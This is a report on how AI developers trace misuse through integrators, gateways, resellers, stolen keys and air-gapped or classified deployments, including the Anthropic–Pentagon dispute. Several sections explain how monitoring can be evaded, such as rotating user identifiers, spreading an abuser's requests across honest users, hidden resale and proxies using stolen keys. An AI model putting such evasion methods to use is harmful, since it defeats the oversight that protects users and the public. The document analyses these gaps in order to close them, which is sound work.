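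Developers have mostly not turned these features into public safety commitments. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) surveyed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers. Seven mention monitoring users, but the paper lists only Microsoft and NVIDIA as having "downstream attribution", and nothing it describes at either company would identify an abuser. NVIDIA watermarks its models' outputs, which can show that a model produced a text but not who asked for it. Microsoft offers a tool that lets customers monitor their own applications.

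The survey found no mention of downstream attribution in OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework, although both companies accept user identifiers. It understates what developers can do because it did not cover technical documentation for integrators, but it does show that very few developers promise downstream attribution. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is similarly cautious about integrators, and its report says only that monitoring end users "may also be relevant to downstream developers".

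### What hashing protects

A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards. The developer can see that 60 suspicious requests carry the same string without learning whose it is, and the integrator can look up the name in its own records. If someone steals the developer's logs, the strings alone will not reveal the users' names.

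The protection fails if the inputs are easy to guess. An integrator might number its users from 1 to 50,000 and hash the numbers with a well-known function. Anyone who obtained the strings could hash all 50,000 numbers in less than a second and match each string to a user number. Email addresses take longer to guess, but criminals trade long lists of them. The integrator can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash, because nobody can test guesses without the key.

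The secret key also makes it harder for the developer to link accounts. Suppose an abuser signs up with 12 integrators under one email address. If all 12 hash the address the same way without a key, the developer receives the same string from each and can add up the requests. If each uses its own key, the developer receives 12 different strings that it can't link. Keyed hashing is still the better default, because it protects everyone else and a careful abuser would use 12 addresses anyway.

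Hashing does not protect the prompts themselves, which may contain names, addresses or a medical history. Sidhu and colleagues point out that de-anonymisation researchers have repeatedly recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to protect in this way.

### Integrators that don't cooperate

An uncooperative integrator can send no identifiers, or give all its users the same one. It can also create a new identifier for every request. This hides the abuser better, because no single identifier reaches the alarm's threshold. Session identifiers have a similar weakness even when the integrator is honest, because a visitor may get a new one by starting another session.

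The developer can detect the crudest relabelling of users. If a product's million daily requests carry a million different identifiers, the integrator is probably giving the same users new identifiers, and the developer can go back to counting by account. OpenAI keeps this option open by warning that an organisation can lose all its access after repeated violations.

An integrator could protect a valuable customer by spreading that customer's requests across the identifiers of honest users. Each identifier would collect only a few flags, and if the developer blocked any of them, it would block honest users. Only the integrator's own records would show what had happened.

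An integrator can also weaken the system through neglect. OpenAI asks integrators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but it can't easily check whether they do. If an integrator requires only an email address to sign up, a blocked user can return within minutes under a new identifier. *Safety best practices* suggests linking sign-up to an existing account elsewhere, and says that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Each check drives away some honest customers, so an integrator is unlikely to adopt the strictest ones for the developer's benefit alone.

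### Gateways and resellers

Many integrators reach models through a gateway, a service that connects one piece of software to many developers' models, which adds another company to the chain. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the integrator supplies a single identifier, and Vercel forwards it to whichever company serves the request, in the format for that model. For instance, a Claude model on Bedrock receives it as `user_id`.

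On that route, however, Amazon serves the request. The identifier goes to Amazon, and Anthropic receives it only if Amazon passes it on. An integrator can therefore label every request correctly without giving Anthropic any new information.

OpenRouter, another gateway, combines an integrator's identifier for a user into its own hashed identity when a developer or host requires one, according to OpenRouter's *User tracking*. It does not forward the original identifier. To find the person, OpenRouter would have to match the hashed identity to the integrator's account and identifier, and the integrator would then have to match the identifier to a name. If the integrator sends no identifier, all its users share one identity, and a block that one of them causes can affect them all.

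When a platform resells access, the customer behind the account may itself be a company with thousands of users. Anthropic's profiles use the type `application` for an individual user of a product and `passthrough` for a company to which the platform resells access to Claude. A flag on a `passthrough` profile leads the developer to a company, which still has to identify the person.

The profile is only as reliable as the reseller. Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that the reseller supplies the details and that "Anthropic does not verify them". A dishonest reseller could invent 200 small companies and divide one abuser's requests among them. For some purposes, Anthropic can deal with the reseller's customer directly. The reseller can generate a link that sends its customer to Anthropic's Verification Portal, and a profile can then record whether Anthropic has granted that customer special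 permissions, such as one for cybersecurity work.

OpenAI similarly ties access to its specialised cybersecurity models to an approved person, service or organisation. This lets the developer directly identify the customers who can do the most damage, without having to check all 50,000 users of a scheduling product.

A hidden reseller will not register anyone. Anthropic's terms of use forbid users to resell its services, though the `passthrough` category suggests that it allows some platforms to do so by agreement. An unauthorized reseller has a strong incentive to make the traffic look like that of one ordinary customer. The best-documented case of hidden resale also involved theft.

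### Stolen credentials

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered someone using its customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate illicit content. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten people in December. According to *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (Schneier, 2025), the group allegedly ran a paid service whose proxy server relayed its users' requests to Microsoft. The proxy made these requests look like legitimate Azure requests and attached stolen keys to them.

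The keys belonged to innocent companies and the network connection belonged to the proxy, so neither led Microsoft directly to the people writing the prompts. A suspension would have cut off the victims of the theft, and the group could have switched to another stolen key.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in an amended complaint. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and describes the four as the main developers of its tools. According to the complaint, Microsoft identified them through its own investigation and through discovery, the procedure for obtaining evidence in a lawsuit. Even a host with its own digital crimes unit took about seven months to get from the first sign of misuse to these names. Naming the people who built the service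 also does not identify everyone who used it.

Amazon's cloud has the same vulnerability. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, describes an intruder who takes over a customer's AWS identity, sends prompts to models on Bedrock and sells access to others, while the customer is billed. The account holder is well placed to discover the misuse, because AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records each call to a model. Customers can view the last 90 days of these events, but model calls count as read-only, so an administrator who filters for events that changed something won't see them. AWS's threat detection service, GuardDuty, also looks for unusual use of models. A request to raise the account's usage limits is another warning sign if nobody at the company made it.

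CloudTrail records that a call took place, but the prompts can be read only in a separate log, which the customer must turn on. AWS notes that intruders rarely turn it on when they break into an account that had no AI application. The victim may then be able to prove that someone used its account, but not what for. A company that does not use Bedrock can avoid the problem by blocking access to Bedrock's models.

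User identifiers can also help reveal that an API key has been stolen, because a thief who has only the key doesn't know how the integrator creates them. If an account's requests have included identifiers for a year and 5,000 suddenly arrive without them, either somebody has stolen the key or the integrator has released a faulty update. In both cases, the developer should contact the integrator before suspending anyone.

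Mistakes at this stage can harm an integrator whose account someone else misused. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a company wrote that OpenAI had closed its account and that the company suspected its key had leaked. It said it had appealed and received a standard reply that did not explain what OpenAI had found. The post gives only the company's side, and the company had no proof of a leak. But it could hardly look for proof without knowing which requests had caused the flag.

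### From flag to appeal

An investigation starts with a flag, usually from a classifier but sometimes from a person. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure covers operational incidents and may not hold for misuse, but it is a good reason to give users and victims an address to write to.

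Whoever runs the classifier then contacts the next party down the chain. On the developer's own platform, the developer writes to the integrator. On Bedrock, AWS emails the address on the customer's account to ask how the customer is using the service. The inquiry may go unread if that address belongs to an engineer who has since left.

AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* says the customer should then acknowledge the report within 24 hours and, if it is still investigating, say how many more days it needs. The customer should look up the small sample of prompt identifiers that AWS supplies, check for unauthorised access, and search the rest of its traffic for a wider pattern, since one abuser may have found a weakness that others can use.

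This works only if the customer has kept the right records. Bedrock's prompt logging is off by default, and a customer that never turned it on can't look up the sample. A customer that logged the prompts but not the users can read the requests but can't tell who sent them. Anthropic therefore advises integrators to store an identifier with each call. With such records, the integrator in the example could find its one abuser among 50,000 users even if it had never sent an identifier to the developer, though the search would take longer and the integrator would have to be willing to do it.

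After investigating, the customer should tell AWS what it found and what it changed. If it believes there was no violation, it should explain why, ideally with example prompts and a description of its business. For example, a security company might show that the suspicious requests came from a test its client had ordered. AWS can compare this explanation with any flagged content it holds.

If the customer doesn't answer, AWS may suspend its access to a model or to all of Bedrock. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since the email may have gone to the wrong person, but the threat of suspension gives careless customers a reason to respond. A contract can also require an answer by a deadline. Suspension is harsh on an integrator's users, because all 50,000 can lose the product if the integrator doesn't reply.

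OpenAI can reduce this risk by restricting a single identifier while the integrator investigates. It also offers a record that integrators can use as an alternative to email. According to *Safety*, part of OpenAI's technical reference, the record contains the identifier and shows whether the notice is a warning or a deactivation. The integrator's software can retrieve the record and send it straight to the team that handles abuse. OpenAI calls the record a "safety case", but it is unrelated to the Safety Cases in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

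The last stage is an appeal, and few appeals have succeeded where figures exist. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4% of those appealed. The bans may have been largely correct, or the reviewers may have had too little information to recognise mistakes. The totals don't separate integrators from private users, so they are weak evidence of how a business with a stolen key would fare.

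An end user whom OpenAI blocks by mistake has less recourse than an integrator. The user may have no OpenAI account and has to ask the integrator to appeal. If the block falls under the biology and chemistry rules, OpenAI can't undo it for a single identifier. The integrator could restore access by giving the user a new identifier, but a dishonest integrator would do the same for an abuser, and OpenAI would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

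## Getting information out of an air-gapped network

When a model runs in an ordinary cloud, the developer can get more information through a change to a setting or a contract. On an air-gapped network, the developer needs permission, and the operator must then copy the data, check what it reveals and carry it off the network. The operator is whoever runs the equipment on the site, either the deployer itself or a contractor acting as host.

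### What the air gap removes

The developer can't run its own classifiers on live requests because the requests never reach it, and it receives no logs automatically. It also can't repair the model remotely, suspend an abuser or switch the model off.

If a developer discovers that a certain phrasing gets past its model's safeguards, it can block the phrasing on its own service that day, search any stored traffic for earlier uses and suspend the accounts responsible. At an isolated site, the phrasing keeps working until the operator installs a fix, and only the operator can find out whether anyone has used it. The developer can still warn the operator's staff by phone or by email outside the isolated network, but it has to know which sites run the affected version.

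### Anthropic's evidence in court

The most detailed public account of how much access a developer has comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. The Department said it feared that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation, and Anthropic replied by describing how little access it had.

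In a court declaration on 20 March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote that Anthropic has no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff can't log into the Department's systems or see what military users enter into Claude (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). Anthropic can supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, approve. AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals* describes the system in the declaration as air-gapped and managed by a third-party contractor.

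Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with an appeals court in April, adds that the company "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" once Claude is in operational use. Anthropic can therefore influence how the model behaves for the Department only before deployment.

S&P Global reports that at a hearing on 24 March the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, did not dispute that Anthropic has no ability to alter Claude on government systems. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model there without the Department's consent, although it said an audit was under way. In August, Judge Rita Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had effectively conceded that the risk of interference during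 an operation was unfounded. The government did not claim that its audit had found any wrongdoing.

Anthropic won that case but lost a parallel one in September, when a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority read a second statute as covering suppliers with no hostile intent, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic.

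Anthropic had an interest in saying that it lacked access, but its opponent had strong reason to challenge the claim and did not. The admission is also awkward for a company that emphasises safety, because without access Anthropic can't detect or prevent violations of its own usage policy on these systems. The evidence covers one customer under the arrangements of early 2026, and another isolated customer could agree to share more.

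According to the District Court, Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a safeguard that records risk scores for prompts. The safeguard can't block requests, and Anthropic can't see the scores because they stay inside the network.

Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This could mean that the model worked very well, or that users had serious problems and nobody told Anthropic.

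### How isolated customers obtain a frontier model

The Department received Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, so Anthropic's part in deployment ended once it supplied the model. Google sells a more standardised product, Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's software on equipment at the customer's site. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that Google made its Gemini models generally available in the air-gapped configuration, and that early adopters included several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese company KDDI.

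Google's product for running Gemini on premises ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks. Shirodkar, in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on premises*, calls it "fully managed". At an isolated site, management requires people who can enter the building, and they might work for Google, a contractor or the customer. A buyer should find out who employs them before signing, because they may be able to read the logs.

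SiliconANGLE (2025) lists audit logging, "zero-touch updates" and tools for detecting harmful content among the release's features. Without an outside connection, however, somebody has to bring the update files in before they can install automatically.

The audit logs record administrative activity and access to resources. Google Cloud's *Audit logs overview* says they are for finding out "who did what, where, and when", and the company's *Audited components* includes the platform's pre-trained AI services. A log could therefore show that an employee called an AI service at two in the morning, but, as with AWS's CloudTrail, it may not include the prompt. The buyer should check separately whether the system stores prompts and for how long. Google Cloud also offers monitoring with alerts, but on an isolated network an alert can reach only the people inside it.

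The platform can also run Google's open-weight Gemma models. If an operator brings one in on a disk, the developer may not know that the site exists.

### Ways across the gap

NIST's workshops left open how to monitor an air-gapped system. The table lists five possible channels. "Documented" means that the court record or Google's product material describes the practice.

| Channel | What reaches the developer | Delay | Main weakness | Status |
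|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and logs that the operator runs | Nothing, unless another channel carries it | None for the operator | The developer can't tell whether the classifier works | Documented |
| Monthly counts, exported after review | Totals by category | Up to a month, plus review | No context | Proposal |
| Incident report carried out by hand | A description, and perhaps a prompt that reproduces the fault | Time to notice the fault, plus review | Somebody has to notice and take the trouble | Customer feedback documented; routine incident reports a proposal |
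| Developer's staff on site | Whatever the operator lets them repeat outside | Depends on the operator's approval | They may learn of a fault and be unable to report it | Documented as possible, under the customer's control |
| Exchange when a new version is installed | Feedback and requests from testing | Until the next version | Faults in the old version may go unmentioned | Testing and feedback documented; incident reporting a proposal |

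Local classifiers become less useful as attackers invent new methods. The developer can send updated classifiers, which are easier to move than logs because an incoming file contains none of the site's secrets, though the operator still has to check it for malicious code. Someone at the site must also read the classifiers' results, especially with a safeguard like Claude Gov's, which records a high score but lets the request through.

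An incident report can contain much more information than a count. Ramasamy's evidence was that Claude does not change by itself after deployment, so a developer that has kept a copy of the same version can try to reproduce a fault outside the network. Suppose an assistant at an isolated waterworks tells an engineer to open a valve that should stay closed. The operator can replace the names and pressures in the prompt with invented ones and check that the altered prompt still produces the error. The operator then sends out the altered prompt, the model version, the settings and any standing instructions given to the model.

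The developer might run this prompt 100 times and find that it fails 12 times, which gives the developer a fault to measure and try to correct. Sometimes the error will disappear when the operator changes the details. The operator then knows that the details matter, but may have little it can safely send.

Operators are more likely to report refusals than answers the model should have withheld. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the District Court, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to correct the problem when it became aware of it. A refusal stops people from doing their work, so they complain. If a model helps too readily with something dangerous, the person who asked has no reason to complain, and nobody else may notice.

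Developer staff working on site could recognise such a problem, adjust the classifier and help write the altered prompts. But according to Anthropic's brief, the Department alone would grant any cleared Anthropic engineer access to a deployed model, and the engineer would work under the Department's oversight. An engineer who found a serious fault might not be allowed to tell colleagues at headquarters. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a few facts the engineer may report, such as the model version and the type and severity of the fault.

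The two sides are already in contact when a new version arrives. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Department then test the replacement with prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not supervise these tests, but it responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

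When an operator installs a new model, it could also report on the old one. It could save each of the old model's failures as a test, run the tests on the new model, and send out only the results. If the new model repeated 9 of 40 old failures, and 6 of those 9 involved translation, the developer would know to investigate translation without seeing any of the site's documents.

This channel is too slow for urgent problems. If a new version arrives every six months, a fault that appears in the first week will go unreported for almost six months. An operator that skips a version, perhaps because testing is expensive, also skips the report.

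### What 200 flags can show

Suppose an isolated site makes 200,000 requests a month and its local classifier flags 0.1% of them. Only monthly totals by category leave the site, so the developer learns that 120 requests were flagged for cyberattacks, 50 for weapons, 20 for fraud and 10 for biology.

The 200 flags show that the classifier is running. If the site made as many requests the next month but the total fell to zero, the classifier would almost certainly have failed or been turned off, and the developer should call the operator.

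The developer can also look for changes in the number of flags. If the flags arise independently, chance alone will typically move a total of 200 by about 14 in either direction. A rise to 210 means little, but the developer should ask about a rise to 300. Changes in small categories are harder to interpret. The biology count will typically vary by about three, so 13 flags would be unremarkable. The operator must also report the total number of requests, because 300 flags could just mean that the site made 300,000 requests that month.

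The developer can't tell from the totals whether anybody misused the model. At the error rate assumed in the earlier examples, one false flag for every 1,000 harmless requests, the site would produce about 200 flags a month with no misuse. If the error rate were half that, the same total would include about 100 genuine flags. Error rates from other customers offer little guidance, since analysts at a defence site may legitimately write about weapons all day.

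The totals leave out everything the classifier missed. Like the anonymised metrics in Bedrock's older arrangement, they also don't show how many people were involved or whether the model complied.

The totals also arrive late. A suspicious request made on 2 March goes into the total that closes on 31 March. If review takes two weeks, the developer learns of the request in mid-April, about six weeks after it was made, and only as one of 200 in the total.

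Most of these gaps would shrink if somebody at the site read the flagged requests. Reviewing 200 flags a month at three minutes each takes ten hours. Suppose the reviewer finds that 188 were routine work, 9 were unclear and 3 were misuse, with the misuse coming from two accounts. The operator can deal with those two users at once. The developer learns, without any prompt leaving the site, that at most 12 of the 200 flags, or 6%, deserved attention, and it can supply a classifier better suited to the site.

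Missed cases are harder to measure. The reviewer could read 500 randomly chosen unflagged requests, but finding no misuse among them would only make a rate above about 0.6% unlikely, so up to 1,200 harmful requests a month could still be passing unnoticed. It would be better for the developer to write 100 prompts it knows to be dangerous and ask the operator to run them through the local classifier. If the classifier caught 83, the operator could report that number freely, because the developer wrote the prompts. But the test would only measure performance against attacks the developer already knows.

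Even totals alone can reveal changes in a site's work. If the biology count rises from 10 to 60 in a month, an outsider might guess that the site has begun a new project. A reviewer can hide this by rounding the numbers or merging small categories, but the small categories may include the most dangerous kinds of misuse. The operator and the developer need to decide in advance which categories must stay separate.

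### Should the operator monitor alone?

The operator is better placed than the developer to supervise people at the site, because it can see both the content of their exchanges with the model and what came of them. It can also act within minutes, while the developer can't act there at all. Every export is also another chance for confidential material to leak, and an operator that has accepted the drawbacks of an air gap presumably takes that risk seriously.

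The Department's fear of interference is a weaker argument against sharing information. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote its risk assessment, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. A live connection could create that danger, but the developer could not send commands back through a reviewed list of totals on a disk.

The operator needs the developer's help to supervise the model itself. A static model keeps its faults until the developer trains a replacement, and the developer can't correct a fault that it doesn't know about. The developer can also compare sites. Three strange answers at one site may look like accidents, but the same answers at ten sites suggest a defect in the model.

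Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument to Michael in January 2026. He wrote that the company's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' capabilities, edge cases and failure modes. Amodei was defending restrictions on use, but the same knowledge helps diagnose faults. Michael called the model a "black box" as a reason to distrust it, but an operator that can't explain the model's behaviour has more need of the people who trained it, even if they can explain it only in part.

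The Department is a capable tester, and the District Court noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss vulnerabilities that Anthropic introduced. An operator with those resources may need little help deciding whether to accept a model, though a hospital or a water utility would need more. But the Department tests models before operational use, so its tests can't replace reports of what goes wrong afterwards.

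The sensible division is for the operator to read the content and deal with its own users, and for the developer to receive reviewed monthly totals, the model version and altered prompts that reproduce faults. As with customer-held storage, this arrangement is weakest when the operator is the abuser, because the operator also writes the totals and the developer has no independent record to check them against.

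## When the use itself is classified

An air gap stops data from leaving a network automatically, while secrecy rules limit what people may tell each other. The two obstacles often occur together, but either can exist alone. The operator of the isolated waterworks could phone the developer and describe the valve error. On a classified cloud system, the developer's classifiers might check every prompt even though most of its employees are not allowed to know what any prompt contained.

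### Clearance and need-to-know

A security clearance is a government's decision, usually after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. To see a particular secret, the person also needs a work-related reason, which officials call need-to-know. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who supports a logistics unit has no right to read about a raid that another unit is planning, even if both units use the same model.

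Companies also need a clearance, called a facility clearance, to support classified projects. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of Defense granted Anthropic one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting. Even with that clearance, Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude.

Suppose a developer's cleared employee works at a military headquarters where analysts use the model to summarise intercepted messages. The model takes the date 03/04 to mean 4 March when the writer meant 3 April, and a planning document has the date wrong by a month. The developer has 40 people at its head office who could work on the fault, but none has a clearance. The employee can't forward the messages to them, and may also be forbidden to mention where the messages came from, what the analysts were planning, or that the unit uses the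 model at all. An employee who breaks these rules can lose the clearance and face prosecution.

The fault is hardly a secret, since anyone could type an ambiguous date into a public chatbot. The employee could invent a harmless message that triggers the same error, but an authorised reviewer would have to approve its release. Even an invented message can hint at what the unit watches through its language or subject. The reviewer will take the blame for a leak and get little credit for a better model, so refusing or delaying is safer for the reviewer.

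If two of the 40 colleagues were cleared and the Department agreed that they needed to know, the employee could brief them in full, but those two still couldn't explain the fault to the other 38. They could ask for more work on dates without giving a reason, but their request would compete with requests backed by evidence.

### A question about a raid

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two unnamed sources who said the military used Claude during the operation. Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and a platform made by Palantir, a software company with many Pentagon contracts. Palantir was therefore the integrator between Anthropic and the Department.

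Axios could not confirm Claude's precise role in the raid. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid but played no meaningful role in it.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude, and had implied disapproval. Albergotti writes that the subject came up during a regular check-in between the two companies, and that the Palantir executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved, became alarmed and told the Pentagon about the conversation.

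Anthropic called that account false. Its spokesman said the company had not discussed the raid with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception could cover a check-in at which somebody asked how the model had performed. Anthropic later suggested in court that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

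In evidence before the District Court, Under Secretary Emil Michael described a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, objected on legal or moral grounds, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the Department imposed any sanctions, Dario Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the use.

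All the public accounts come from officials and spokespeople, and nobody has published the exact wording of the question. The companies may well have talked about Claude's military work, and the Palantir executive may have mistaken an ordinary question for a challenge. The question may also have been meant to express disapproval.

The dispute predated the question. Since autumn 2025 the Department had been asking Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic had refused to drop its two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But Michael's memorandum of 2 March 2026 cited the conversation as the last of several events that had made Anthropic a greater risk. He wrote that Anthropic had questioned a past use that its existing terms clearly permitted, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working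 in a future operation.

Anthropic had few other ways to find out. Its usage policy was only a contractual promise, and its spokesperson told Axios that the company worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance, so asking a partner was a normal part of the arrangement. But Palantir depends on the Department as a customer and, according to Albergotti, on principle does not control how the US government uses its technology. It had much more reason to warn the Department about a supplier that might object than to answer that supplier.

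A contract could reduce the risk of such misunderstandings by listing questions the developer may ask without implying an objection. These might cover the model version, the error rate, and whether anyone has reported a failure. The developer would not need to ask whether Claude took part in a named raid, because it can correct most faults without knowing that.

Without an agreed route for reports, the developer may not learn even that its model might be connected to mass deaths. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Bloomberg News asked Amodei about an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and he said he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike. If it had, and the model had made an error, Anthropic would have had no way to investigate the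 error.

### The supply-chain-risk designation in court

In early March the Department formally excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk under two laws. It cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

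The District Court set aside one of them on 27 August. The law in question concerns sabotage by an adversary, and Judge Rita Lin found no sign that Anthropic planned any. She wrote that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions, even if the questions lead the Department to doubt its trustworthiness. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

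The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority did not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts, not the open enforcement of agreed restrictions.

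The appeals court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, so it did not rule that a supplier can be excluded just for asking an integrator a question. But the Department included the question among its reasons and won, so a cautious developer might now tell its staff not to ask such questions.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive, a small basis for a forecast.

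### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified systems on 27 February, the day the Department's deadline for Anthropic expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses, or "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract otherwise allows "all lawful purposes". On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including through purchased data, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

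OpenAI's design differs from Anthropic's. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI runs the safety classifiers and can update them. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", a phrase the company does not define. OpenAI claims that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

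OpenAI controls its classifiers, an advantage over Anthropic, which couldn't see the scores from Claude Gov's safeguard. If OpenAI finds a new way around its safeguards, it should be able to update the classifiers on the classified system without waiting for a new model. The company does not say whether its staff can see the classifiers' results or only maintain the software.

Even if cleared staff are allowed to read the flagged exchanges, the text alone may not show whether anyone has crossed a red line. For example, an analyst might ask the model to match 5,000 names with purchased location data and list everyone who visited a certain building. A classifier could recognise this as bulk tracking, but it might not be able to tell whether the people were Americans, and the contract prohibits tracking Americans only if the tracking is deliberate. A cleared researcher could ask the analyst's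 unit, but the Department decides whether the researcher needs to know the answer.

Autonomous weapon use is similarly hard to monitor. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The exchange might show that the model recommended 80 targets in an hour, but not whether an officer examined each one or approved the whole list without reading it. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule prevents fully autonomous use because such weapons would need a model on the device. The rule makes that use harder, but a weapon with a reliable connection could still receive instructions from a model in the cloud.

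OpenAI could therefore check some things itself, such as which model is running and what kinds of request arrive, if its staff have the access that the company's description implies. To verify the red lines, it would also need facts that only the Department can supply, so "independently" is too strong a word.

OpenAI does not say in its account whom the cleared staff may tell. Under the ordinary rules, they could speak to the customer and to cleared colleagues with a need to know. A researcher who found a serious breach might be unable to describe it to OpenAI's chief executive or board. If so, they would have to decide whether to end an important contract on the word of an employee who could not explain why.

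The released contract papers may contain an answer in an amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, but the government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. The same document allows OpenAI to send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, to help government staff use the system. These engineers could notice faults that nobody at head office would see, but their job of making the deployment succeed is hard to combine with looking for reasons to stop it.

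The only remedy OpenAI names for a breach is terminating the contract. That would be a severe response to one unit's misuse of the model, and the government might retaliate. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

OpenAI controls the classifiers, so a milder remedy could be to update them to refuse the type of request involved. But the Department would object to refusals during an operation, which is much of what it said it feared from Anthropic. Under the appeals court's broad reading of the law, a supplier that blocked a lawful use might count as a supply chain risk, even if its contract allowed it to do so.

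Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in a clause of one of the released documents. OpenAI said that it had rejected that wording and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The clause is good evidence that the Department wanted fewer refusals, but not that OpenAI agreed to this.

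Later reporting reveals little about how the safeguards work in practice. OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement reflects the red lines. The company has not published the full agreement, and its description of it contains no figures for flags, reviews or refusals on classified systems.

### The terms other developers accepted

In May the Department announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement permits "lawful operational use", and The Decoder presumes that the other seven accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. Even if they did, they may not have OpenAI's classifiers or cleared researchers. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI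 deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one contractor, which it does not name, said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations.

The documents that The Intercept obtained about Google and xAI contain no "System Oversight" section. This is only weak evidence that the companies have no such terms, because the government had not yet released the two companies' contracts for classified networks.

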